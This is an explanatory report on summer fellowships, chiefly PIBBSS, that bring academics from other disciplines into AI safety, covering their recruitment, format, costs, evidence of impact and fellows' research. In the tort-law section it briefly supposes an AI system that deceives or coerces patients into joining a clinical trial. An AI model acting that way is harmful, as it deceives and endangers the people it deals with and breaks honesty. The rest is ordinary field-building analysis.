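# Summer research fellowships that bring academics from other disciplines into AI safety

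## Why AI safety programmes recruit from other disciplines

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, above all severe harm from very capable ones. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, an early training programme's announcement, says the systems should still do what their users want when they have become much more capable than those users. The field is young, and most people who entered it early had trained for something else.

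Since 2022 several organisations have paid philosophers, neuroscientists, physicists, mathematicians, lawyers and other academics to spend some weeks or months on AI safety, hoping that some will stay. One such programme, the PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), has run every year since 2022. All of these programmes are attempts at field-building, which is work to increase the number, skill or variety of people in a research field rather than to do the research itself.

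Luke Muehlhauser studied part of the history of field-building outside AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for its own funding of research on AI risk. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, including workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

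Outsiders built American bioethics, the case he examined most thoroughly. Until the 1960s, doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment then raised questions that the profession mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, many as staff or visiting fellows of new centres that foundations helped to pay for. One of these, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did.

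The centres and fellowships may not deserve all the credit for that. The explanation Muehlhauser finds most compelling is that organised medicine in the United States had given up its authority over the subject, which left room for bioethicists. In Europe, where medical societies kept that authority, bioethicists stayed marginal. He also thinks the American funders were lucky in how much their early efforts achieved. He chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research and partly because good histories of them existed, so he probably missed fields that funders tried to build and nobody remembers. The cases he studied support the claim that such efforts "often work", but they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

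### What a fellowship offers

A fellowship here means a paid, fixed-term research stay with a cohort. Fellows usually have a mentor, an established AI safety researcher who guides their project, and are usually expected to produce a piece of work. *Assessing SERI/CHERI/CERI summer program impact by surveying fellows* reports that the summer programmes of three university-linked initiatives on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) lasted eight weeks in Switzerland and ten at Stanford and Cambridge. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives its fellows three months to work on a project, learn the field and meet the people in it, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022).

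Other ways of bringing someone into a field offer only some of these things. A course teaches what researchers already know, generally to people who keep their jobs or studies. A workshop lasts only days. A grant pays for time to work. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), for example, lists $41,869 for an anonymous student's third and fourth years of a PhD in machine learning, with a focus on AI forecasting. But the money doesn't come with a supervisor or colleagues, so it suits people who are already in the field. A PhD provides both and ends in a thesis, but it takes several years, and students must commit to it before they have tried the subject. A summer fellowship lets a neuroscientist with a post and a tentative interest in AI try the subject with much less commitment.

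### The argument in four steps

For a fellowship of this kind to enlarge the field, four claims have to be true.

1. Suitable academics exist outside the field. The number and quality of applicants bear on this, as do mentors' judgements of the people they end up with.
2. A few months are enough to make them useful. Here the evidence is the work that fellows finish, and whether AI safety researchers go on to use it.
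3. Some of them stay. To know this, someone has to look up what fellows are doing a year or several years later. Staying need not mean leaving a university, since a philosopher who keeps working on AI safety from a philosophy department has also stayed.
4. They would not have come otherwise. This calls for a comparison with similar people who did not take part.

These claims combine by multiplication. In a hypothetical programme with 20 fellows, if half become useful, half of those stay, and two in five of those who stay would not have entered the field otherwise, the programme has added two researchers. Halving any one of these fractions halves the result. Organisers can count applications and read their fellows' papers, so their reports usually include some evidence of suitability and usefulness. It is much harder for them to find out what a fellow would have done that summer, and over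 the next five years, without the offer.

### What holds academics back

Many academics have reasons to consider leaving their field. *Ten simple rules for designing your career pivot* (Moore and Bharat, 2026) describes research funding cuts, topics that have become off limits and a tightening job market, which affect scientists at all career stages. This suggests that AI safety programmes have more potential recruits than they would have had a few years ago, although the paper is a guide for people considering a change and does not estimate how many there are. Wanting to leave a discipline also does not make someone suited to AI safety.

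Universities, however, tend to penalise people who change subject, starting at PhD admission. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) measures how far applicants to PhD programmes were moving from their earlier discipline. The average move was associated with a 5.3% lower probability of admission. This difference is small in absolute terms (0.80 percentage points off a baseline of 15.0%), but it remained after controls for academic achievement and demographic characteristics. The difference was larger after admission. Among students who enrolled, the average move was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation hazard, which is the rate at which students who are still enrolled finish their degree. The researchers found no reliable evidence that those who moved compensated with unusually influential publications, either on average or at the top end.

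These figures are associations, and people who change discipline may differ from those who don't in ways that application forms don't record. However, selection by admissions committees probably biases the figures downward. If committees are good at spotting which switchers will succeed, an unselected group of switchers would have done worse after enrolment than those who were admitted.

The best-known evidence on what happens when established researchers change subject is Hill and colleagues' 2025 *Nature* paper, *The pivot penalty in research*. They used millions of papers and patents to measure how far each new piece of work departed from its author's earlier work. For papers, the measure compares the journals cited in the new paper with those the author cited before. The score is zero if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions, and one if there is no overlap. The impact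 of the work, judged mainly by citations, fell steeply as the score rose, and papers with the highest scores were much less likely to be among the most cited. The decline appeared in nearly every field and also among scientists who turned to COVID-19 when the pandemic began, who are perhaps the closest parallel to researchers who change subject because the new one seems urgent.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of the working paper behind this study praised the data and the breadth of the framework but thought the paper under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also raised alternative explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned using journals rather than fields as the unit of analysis.

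By this measure, a philosopher of action who writes about whether an AI system can have intentions may hardly have moved, since they may still cite mostly philosophy journals, whereas one who retrains to run experiments on neural networks has moved a long way. If the penalty carries over to AI safety at all, it should therefore affect programmes that ask fellows to apply their existing methods to a new problem less than programmes that ask them to start again. The penalty is also a reason to doubt that a few months are enough, because expertise that took ten years to build loses much of its value in the move, and a summer with a mentor can replace only part of it.

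The move into AI safety also has a social side. Much of the early AI safety community overlapped with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with the rationalist community, which is interested in better reasoning. Both have their own vocabulary. In feedback on a 2020 fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford, one fellow complained of too much of an "in" culture around the two communities, and another felt unwelcome in some heavily EA conversations where the others had more background. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* describes these as isolated comments from a cohort of 27, most of whom liked the culture. But the feedback comes only from people who applied and got in, so it doesn't show how many academics the same culture had put off earlier.

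A young field can antagonise neighbouring disciplines. Muehlhauser describes how advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology courted the public before doing much technical work. They also disparaged cryobiologists and chemists, the scientists whose knowledge was closest to theirs. He thinks it plausible that the hostility that followed stunted both fields. One reason to invite academics into AI safety as paid colleagues is to avoid repeating this.

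### A precedent in behavioural economics

Behavioural economics, which uses findings from psychology to improve economic research, has a summer programme that looks like a model for these fellowships. The Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, started it in 1994 and holds it every other year. Each one brings together about 30 people for up to two weeks of lectures, seminars and individual mentoring. The prominent behavioural economists David Laibson and Matthew Rabin have led it since 2004. The foundation counts the institute of June and July 2026 as the sixteenth, which makes about 480 places in 32 years. The programme is also cheap, with an award of $199,998 for 2026, or roughly $6,700 a place.

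The Russell Sage Foundation says in *2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute* that "most leaders in the field" were once students at the institute. That would be a remarkable record, but the foundation sponsors the institute and provides no list of leaders or comparison group. The institute is for young researchers who already want an academic career in behavioural economics, and it offers them two weeks with some of the most important people in the subject. The ablest of them would want to go even if they learned nothing there, and the organisers would want to admit them. Many future leaders would therefore attend whether or not the institute changed anyone's career. It may well have done so, but the foundation's claim does not show that it did.

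Participants also stay close to their original discipline. The eligibility rules in Russell Sage Foundation's *Behavioral Economics (BE)* admit candidates from psychology, political science, law and business only if they have advanced training in formal economics. Most participants are economists who add some psychology and can then look for jobs in economics departments, where their degrees still count. A physicist who takes up AI safety has no such department to go back to. The summer institutes were also part of a longer run of funding for behavioural economics. According to AAPSS's *About Eric Wanner*, Wanner, a psychologist by training, had started a research initiative in the subject at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation before he became Russell Sage's president.

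### AI safety summer programmes before 2022

AI safety had summer programmes well before PIBBSS. From 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of alignment, ran one with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. According to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, the fifth annual edition was a two-week retreat in August 2019 for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers, with free food and lodging. Participants spent the time on CFAR's reasoning techniques, MIRI's view of the problem and several days of research with MIRI staff. *AI Summer Fellows Program* describes an earlier edition that lasted 18 days and had a group of just over 20.

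The effect of such a programme is hard to determine, as one participant's story shows. Scott Garrabrant was a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles, when he attended the three-week programme of 2015. In an account that CFAR published as a case study of its impact, he said that he had been deciding between a postdoctoral post in combinatorics and a job at MIRI, and that the programme led him to commit to MIRI. He joined that December and became the main author of its work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) attributed his hiring, and that of Mihály Bárász, to both its fundraiser and its summer workshops.

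So there was a suitable mathematician, who became very useful and stayed. It is much less clear whether he would have come without the programme, because he had made progress on some of MIRI's research problems before it began and was already considering a job there.

The Future of Humanity Institute's fellowship, which grew out of an earlier one at the Centre for Effective Altruism, was closer to the later programmes. Each fellow had a project and normally a mentor. FHI's *Summer Research Fellowship* describes the expected result of the six weeks as a research article or something similar. In 2020 the pandemic forced the programme online. About 300 people applied that year, up from about 90 the year before, and the programme ended up with 27 places. Thirteen fellows worked on AI governance, only three on technical AI safety, and the rest on biosecurity, policy and broad questions about the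 long-term future.

The organisers, Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, expected most of the value to come from career decisions, contacts and skills rather than finished research. Fellows seem to have agreed. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable), they rated mentoring 1.73, introductions to the institute's researchers 1.67 and the final presentations 1.00. At the start, the median fellow knew five people with more experience whom they could ask for advice, and by the end of the six weeks they knew another six. One fellow got a paid research position with their mentor, and another won two grants to continue. Two became less inclined towards research careers, which is also useful to know when choosing a career.

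Hadshar and Lorch judged that the summer was clearly worth running but not clearly an outstanding success. They warned that their evaluation was probably biased towards the positive, because they had not thought about how to draw out criticism. They planned to survey the fellows again after six months and perhaps after two years. The institute did not open the fellowship to applications in 2021.

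## The PIBBSS fellowship: whom it recruits and how it is run

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship has kept the old name.

Alignment researchers cannot experiment on the AI systems that worry people most, because those systems do not exist yet. Researchers can study today's systems and hope the findings carry over, or work out mathematically how an ideal agent would behave. PIBBSS bets that parallels with natural systems can also help, since intelligent behaviour already exists in brains, animal colonies and human institutions. The people who know most about these are neuroscientists, biologists and social scientists, few of whom work on AI safety.

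Evolution is a common example of such a parallel. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people want many other things and often use contraception. Some alignment researchers conclude that an AI system could likewise end up with goals other than the one its developers trained it to pursue. However, natural selection acts on genes, whereas training changes the artificial network itself, so the parallel may not hold. In its reflections on the first summer, PIBBSS stressed the need to watch for such differences. The organisers also said they were sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and wanted a specific reason to think a discipline would help with a problem.

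Ammann and Dušan Nešić, the operations lead, quote a fellow from the 2023 cohort who learned that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over one-to-one to interpretability, and that some may not lead to anything useful there (Nora and Dusan, 2024). Interpretability is research on what the internal parts of a trained AI model represent and compute.

The organisers of the 2022 cohort found that knowledge transferred most smoothly to theoretical questions about agency and complex systems, where alignment researchers and academics already share much of their vocabulary. It transferred least well to "prosaic" alignment, which means making AI systems safe when developers build them with extensions of today's machine learning. Most of the fellows who made progress there already knew some machine learning. The organisers also thought that prosaic alignment was closest to practical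 use and that the theoretical work would improve safety mostly indirectly. This is a difficulty for the founding idea, because outsiders' knowledge seems easiest to apply to the work furthest from practical use.

One reply is that the field needs some research of this kind even if most of it fails. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a larger training programme that takes people from every background, made this argument in a comment on a funding appeal by PIBBSS. He thought much of the research PIBBSS supported had a low chance of succeeding, but might be critical if more conventional approaches to alignment failed. He preferred MATS's own mixture of basic and applied research as a strategy for the whole field. But since AI companies and MATS already covered the applied side, he thought it made sense for PIBBSS to cover neglected basic research, and he gave it $25,000. His main worry was that PIBBSS might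 be moving towards mainstream interpretability.

### Who applies and who gets in

For the first cohort, in 2022, PIBBSS advertised for researchers in evolutionary biology, ecology, cognitive science, neuroscience, linguistics, sociology, political economy, legal theory, statistical mechanics and media studies. 121 people applied. The organisers set a work task for about 60 and interviewed about 40. In the end, 20 took up places. That is about one applicant in six, compared with one in eleven for the Future of Humanity Institute's fellowship in 2020. The organisers' retrospectives on 2023 and 2024 give no applicant numbers, so it is hard to tell whether the programme has become more selective.

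About five of the 20 fellows came from philosophy, mostly formal philosophy and philosophy of science. Four came from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. They worked with 14 mentors.

Of the 20 fellows, six had had almost no contact with AI risk before they applied, ten had heard of it but had not taken part in technical discussions, and four had technical experience. The programme therefore found people outside the field who were willing to spend a summer on it, although most of them had already heard of the problem.

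Mentors seem to have thought well of the fellows they worked with. Of the ten who answered a survey in 2022, eight said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, including six who said it had been better. According to PIBBSS's 2024 retrospective, six of eight mentors rated that year's outcome 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine thought they would likely want to mentor again. These numbers are small, and the mentors had agreed to take part, so they probably liked the idea from the start. But experienced researchers' time is scarce in this field, and mentors who felt they had wasted theirs would have had little reason to do it again.

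Judging from the 2022 applicants, the organisers thought they had done particularly well at reaching philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, and acceptably with biologists and computational social scientists. They thought they had done badly with legal and political theorists, institutional economists, political economists and analytical sociologists, even though the advertisement had named legal theory, political economy and sociology. They called this a missed opportunity. The imbalance persisted in 2023, when most projects drew on natural rather than social systems, though the cohort included Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law. Nora and Dusan still believed that social systems held valuable lessons, but they had made more progress with people in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory.

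The founding idea covers both nature and society, so a programme that hears mainly from natural scientists and philosophers tests only part of it. For the cohort that starts in November 2026, PIBBSS (2026) again invites political and economic theorists, along with linguists, media scholars and people from the humanities in general. Its list of fields now begins with mathematics, which was not on the 2022 list.

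Fellows have also become more senior. In 2022, fellows with little research experience had a harder time and would have benefited from more structure, and the organisers decided to take fewer people without graduate-level experience. The average fellow in 2023 had about three more years of research experience than in 2022, and the typical fellow was finishing a PhD or already a postdoc. Seniority rose again in 2024, when the cohort included Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto. The organisers still make exceptions, such as Shaun Raviv, a 2024 fellow who was preparing to write about AI safety as a journalist.

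In the first summer, some fellows also had academic or professional commitments that took time away from their projects or influenced what they chose to work on, so the organisers planned to be more careful about accepting such people. This probably helps projects get finished, but it favours academics who can put everything else aside for three months. They may already be leaving their discipline and, if so, are more likely to have moved into AI safety without the fellowship. A professor with a laboratory and doctoral students has less time to give, but might bring a whole group into the field.

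### A fellow's path from application to symposium

Applicants for the 2026 winter cohort send a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, and can add samples of their work. They do not need a project in mind. Three rounds of interviews follow, in which they discuss their research interests, develop a proposal with the organisers' help and find a mentor. Applications closed on 20 July and the organisers promised decisions by mid-September, which gives successful applicants about two months' notice before any move abroad.

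This suits someone who knows her own subject well but not the open problems in AI safety. It also gives the organisers a lot of influence, because they both judge the applicant and help shape the project. Kidd, whose own programme selects people largely to fit what established mentors want, said that he had not examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows and was not entirely confident that it chose them as well as it could. He urged the organisers to publish their selection process and ask for feedback.

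Before the fellowship starts, fellows join a reading group on AI risk, which lasted six weeks in 2022. The cohort then meets at an opening retreat. The first retreat, near Oxford, had sessions on why AI systems with very different goals might all seek power and resources, on when analogies hold, and on the mathematics of information and of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well). This is the closest the programme comes to a taught course. Fellows otherwise learn about AI safety mainly from their projects, their mentors, each other and a series of talks by researchers from inside and outside the field.

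Most fellows work with one mentor, and a mentor may have two fellows. In 2023 there were 11 mentors for 18 fellows, and a handful of fellows worked without one. The organisers allowed this only if they were excited about the research idea and had good evidence that the person could work independently. Afterwards, they thought it had essentially worked well. Having some fellows work without a mentor also helps with the shortage of mentors, which limits how many newcomers any programme can take.

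Since 2023 fellows have also had to submit written reports on their projects. That year they submitted three, at the start, middle and end. Each covered the research goal, the plan, how the work was supposed to reduce risks from AI, how the project might fail, and progress so far. The fellowship ends with a symposium at which fellows present their work to a wider audience. About 170 people attended the first one.

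### How the format has changed

The first fellowship lasted 12 weeks, in the summer of 2022. Fellows did not have to live in one place, but they could use a shared office in Prague. They received $3,000 a month, and the organisers helped them pay for travel to their mentors. The whole cohort met for two retreats, one near Oxford and one near Prague. In between, the organisers held weekly check-ins, optional co-working sessions and a talk roughly every two weeks.

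The organisers were fairly happy with the research but thought that too little of it had been written up for others to read by the end of the summer. They suspected that academic habits were partly to blame, because fellows often aimed for something like a journal paper when a post on an AI safety forum would have got their ideas discussed sooner. PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, which advertised the second fellowship, said that most fellows were still working on publishable results and that the organisers would not share details without permission.

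A forum post may be better for the field, but it does little for a fellow who wants a university job, because academic hiring committees count papers. A programme that wants some fellows to keep working on AI safety from a university makes that harder if it steers them away from papers. The organisers asked for intermediate outputs as well, which avoids most of the conflict but gives fellows more to write in three months.

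In 2023 they therefore introduced the three reports and the symposium. They also brought the fellows to Prague for six weeks in the second half of the summer, with accommodation and a shared office provided. Nora and Dusan thought that being together had significantly helped the fellows' research and their understanding of AI risk. They were considerably more excited about the results than the year before, and partly credited the reports and their own greater focus on output. But the 2023 fellows were also more experienced, so it is not possible to tell how much of the improvement came from the new format and how much from the choice of fellows.

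In 2024 the fellowship moved to London, where fellows spent the full three months at LISA, an office that many AI safety researchers share. This put them in daily contact with people who already worked in the field. Some said they liked being around so many people working intensely on interesting things, and one preferred LISA to an office without alignment researchers. The programme also got its own director, Clem von Stengel, who organised extra events for the fellows.

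The organisers had to cut the closing retreat for budget reasons, and later concluded that a proper ending mattered more than they had expected. Feedback that year included requests for better cohesion within the cohort, more technical help with experiments and more support after the fellowship. The request for better cohesion may be connected with the loss of the retreat, and perhaps also with the shared office, where fellows had many people outside the cohort to talk to.

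PIBBSS planned its 2025 round for early June to early September and added a track on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The track fits a plan in the 2024 retrospective to seek funders for particular research directions. The organisers had also promised stronger research support and a better balance between technical and theoretical projects. The programme had supported around 50 people before this round, and by July 2026 it counted more than 73 alumni. If that figure excludes the 2026 London cohort, whose fellows were still at work, about 23 people took part in 2025.

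The 2026 summer fellowship was in London again, from June to September. Fellows received $4,000 a month, a third more than the first cohort got, and help with housing.

After the first summer, the organisers considered a longer programme for people who could do research independently, and in January 2024 they began to host research affiliates outside the fellowship, usually for six months. PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. These posts suggest that the organisers do not think three months is always enough. They also help academics, because a fellowship that ends in September leaves its fellows looking for a job.

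### Cape Town

A programme in South Africa has copied much of this format. AI Safety South Africa, a local field-building group, ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026, and the Cooperative AI Foundation provided funding and oversaw the research. According to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the organisers built on the PIBBSS method. PrincInt was a partner, and Nešić sat on the advisory committee. Ten fellows spent three months with mentors from Google DeepMind, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other institutions, starting with a retreat and ending with a public showcase for more than 80 guests. Research managers helped them with their projects and careers.

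The University of Cape Town's UCT AI Initiative recruited quite differently from PIBBSS. Its call for applications, *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), invited exceptional people at any career stage, including undergraduates, and offered $3,000 a month plus accommodation. More than 1,000 people applied and about 1% got in. That rate is far lower than PIBBSS's in 2022, but it doesn't show that the fellows were better, since a call open to undergraduates everywhere attracts many more applications than one for people with graduate research experience. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the programme as a way to develop junior researchers and invest in AI safety in Africa. The programme borrowed the PIBBSS format but not the idea that experts from other disciplines have knowledge that AI safety lacks.

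The organisers explained why they chose Cape Town in *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025), an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. The city is cheaper than British or American centres, offers a high quality of life, and is an option for researchers who face restrictive visa rules elsewhere. They also wanted to give talented Africans a way into the field and to meet growing demand for AI safety researchers at South African universities.

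PIBBSS will also run a fellowship in Cape Town. Its first "winter" fellowship, held during the South African summer from November 2026 to February 2027, will take about 20 researchers and include an opening and a closing retreat. The stipend is $3,000 a month, $1,000 less than in London, but fellows also get accommodation, a return flight, and lunch and dinner at the office on workdays, so some may well have more money to spend than they would in London. Lower costs and easier visas were reasons to hold the earlier programme there, and they probably matter here too. A second cohort each year also roughly doubles the number of places.

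### What a place costs

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term prospects, helped pay for the first summer. For 2023, Austin Chen of Manifund identified grants to PIBBSS of $240,000 from Open Philanthropy and $186,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dividing this $426,000 by that year's 18 fellows gives almost $24,000 each, but this is not a reliable cost per place, because PIBBSS also had other activities and may have had other income. In 2024 the money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and a cooperative AI funder.

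The organisers estimate that one additional fellow costs about $30,000 for three months, though they describe this figure as approximate and possibly too high. At the 2026 London rate, the stipend would account for $12,000, and the rest would have to cover expenses such as housing, travel and office space. The estimate is for adding a fellow to an existing programme, so it presumably excludes most staff costs.

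Two people organised the 2023 fellowship, together filling about one and a half full-time posts, with some outside help. PrincInt recently advertised an operations job at $80,000 to $100,000 a year. If the 2023 work took a full year and were paid at that rate, staff would have added $6,700 to $8,300 for each of the 18 fellows. The full cost of a place would then be roughly $37,000 to $38,000, not counting the mentors' time. This is five or six times the cost of a place at the Russell Sage Foundation's summer institute in behavioural economics, but the fellowship lasts more than six times as long.

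The PIBBSS funding appeal also includes budgets for the whole organisation, from $1.2 million for one year with 10 fellows to $5.1 million for two years with 20 fellows in each. These are much less useful for working out the cost of a place, because they also cover four to eight technical staff. At $30,000 a fellow, the 20 places in the main $3 million budget would account for only about a fifth of it.

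The organisers of the Cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town estimated a cost of $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46 percent of this, research managers' salaries 9 percent and accommodation 10 percent, or about $2,050 for three months, which partly explains the city's appeal. The estimated total is about a third lower than the $30,000 per fellow for PIBBSS, although AI Safety South Africa also had a separate grant of $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for its general costs. Money still limited the programme's size. When the organisers appealed for donations, they could pay for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15. They ended up with 10.

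PIBBSS has had similar trouble planning ahead. Gavin Leech, who has volunteered on its admissions team, wrote that as far as he knew it usually had less than a year of funding, even though its strategy depends on a few big successes that may take years to appear.

Whether $37,000 per fellow is a good price depends on how many fellows the programme adds to the field. In the hypothetical programme described earlier, only two of the 20 fellows would not have entered the field otherwise, so each added researcher would have cost about $370,000. If half the fellows had stayed because of the programme, the cost per added researcher would have been $74,000.

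## The PIBBSS fellowship: research produced and careers changed

PIBBSS's funders pay for both research and new researchers, and the research is easier to inspect. Three projects from 2023 and 2024 show how much it could vary. A law professor applied legal doctrines to AI, a cancer researcher studied the internals of language models, and a third fellow tested a mathematical theory of learning against simulations.

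### Gabriel Weil: charging companies for the risk of catastrophe

Gabriel Weil, whose research was mainly on climate law and policy, joined the 2023 cohort from Touro University's law school. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) examines how lawsuits could make AI companies more careful. Tort law lets people sue those who have harmed them, even without a contract between them. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does to third parties has a reason to prevent it.

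Weil sees two obstacles to this for advanced AI. First, under current American law, an injured person usually has to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and declining to build the system does not count as one. Second, lawsuits cannot compensate for the worst harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company long before it had paid for the damage.

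Weil proposes removing the need to prove negligence through strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. In a reply to a critic, Weil argued that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, but he expected people to dispute whether it is risky enough.

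For the harms that no court could compensate, he turns to punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the actual injury. Suppose an AI system injures a few people in a way that suggests it could have done much worse. The company would then also pay for the catastrophe it risked, in proportion to how likely that was when it released the system. Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for what one injured person would receive:

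S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, such as the probability of extinction multiplied by its cost.
- CP is this person's own compensation, and CT is the total expected harm for which people can be compensated.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this person's injury. If precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, it is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
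- EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. He supposes that releasing it created a one in a million chance of human extinction. He does not put a price on extinction, but a rough one shows how the formula works. The interviewer on the AXRP podcast episode *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, ignoring future generations. N is one millionth of that, or $80 billion.

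Now suppose the system does $100 million of ordinary harm, half by deceiving patients and half through simple dosing mistakes. If the elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for dosing mistakes, the average is 0.6. A deceived patient with $1 million of injuries has suffered 1% of the harm and receives $80 billion × 0.01 × (1 / 0.6), or about $1.33 billion. A patient with the same injuries from a dosing mistake receives $80 billion × 0.01 × (0.2 / 0.6), or about $267 million. The punitive damages for all patients add up to $80 billion.

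The company therefore has a much stronger reason to prevent deception than dosing mistakes. Halving the deception before release would have halved the extinction risk and saved the company $40 billion in punitive damages, while halving the dosing mistakes would have saved it $8 billion.

The example also shows how far the proposal is from current law. The deceived patient's punitive damages are more than 1,300 times the compensation, and the US Constitution limits that ratio. Courts also award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil thinks judges have the power to change the rules on punitive damages, but that legislation is more likely to do it. He told AXRP that liability insurance currently tends to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper assumes companies could insure up to $1 trillion. The prospect of owing $80 billion does not fully deter a company that cannot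 pay it, which is the problem Weil set out to solve.

The scheme also depends on dangerous systems causing smaller, related accidents first. In the comments on his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that it would not work very well if companies expected few such accidents, and that companies might find ways to prevent them without doing much to reduce the larger danger. He therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to the elasticities. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), a workshop paper, similarly objects that harms correlated with the uninsurable risks may be difficult to find. It proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and return the fees it collects to industry for research that reduces those risks.

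Other lawyers have questioned how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in the online magazine Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI. He called estimating risks that never materialised a "formidable epistemic challenge" but pointed out that any policy to reduce AI risk must rest on some such estimate. However, a regulator can act on a rough idea of which systems are most dangerous, whereas a jury has to name a sum. Weil answers that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they do not err systematically in one direction. That is hard to achieve when experts disagree so much. In the example, if the jury believed an expert who put the risk at one in 100,000,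 every award would be ten times larger.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability for companies in general could harm the people it is supposed to protect through its effect on insurance costs.

Weil needed his legal training to identify which doctrines could apply to AI developers, and which of those judges could change without a legislature. He could not supply the values of N and the elasticities, so he asked technical researchers to work on them. He suggested that they list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each whether the system is capable of it and how likely it would be to do it. Adding up the expected harm would give a lower bound for N. Weil thus gave AI safety researchers a new use for their evaluations, which is the kind of exchange between fields that PIBBSS hoped for.

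### Matthew Clarke: features that occur together

Matthew Clarke came to the 2024 cohort from cancer research. According to his online profile, he used computational network models in his PhD at Cambridge to look for better combinations of breast cancer treatments, then worked on treatment resistance at University College London.

His project was in interpretability. A language model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To address this, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a long list. Ideally each latent stands for one concept and researchers can study it by itself, but this assumes that latents are independent of one another. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom checked whether this assumption holds.

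They ran text through two small language models, GPT2-Small and Gemma-2-2b, and recorded which latents were active on each token (a word or part of a word). They then compared how often two latents were both active with how often this would happen by chance. If one latent is active on 1% of tokens and another on 2%, chance would make both active on 0.02%, or 200 tokens in a million. Suppose they are both active on 5,000.

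Some latents are active on so much text that they overlap with almost every other latent. To correct for this, the researchers scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both latents were active by the number on which at least one was. In the example, that is 5,000 divided by 25,000, or 0.2. They used these scores to draw a network of latents and removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 members. They then looked at the text that activated each group.

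Most latents were independent, but a small fraction formed groups. Many pairs occurred together much less often than chance would predict, and some more often. PIBBSS calls this pattern "heavy-tailed", which usually means that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. The researchers make only the weaker claim that the distribution was broader than expected.

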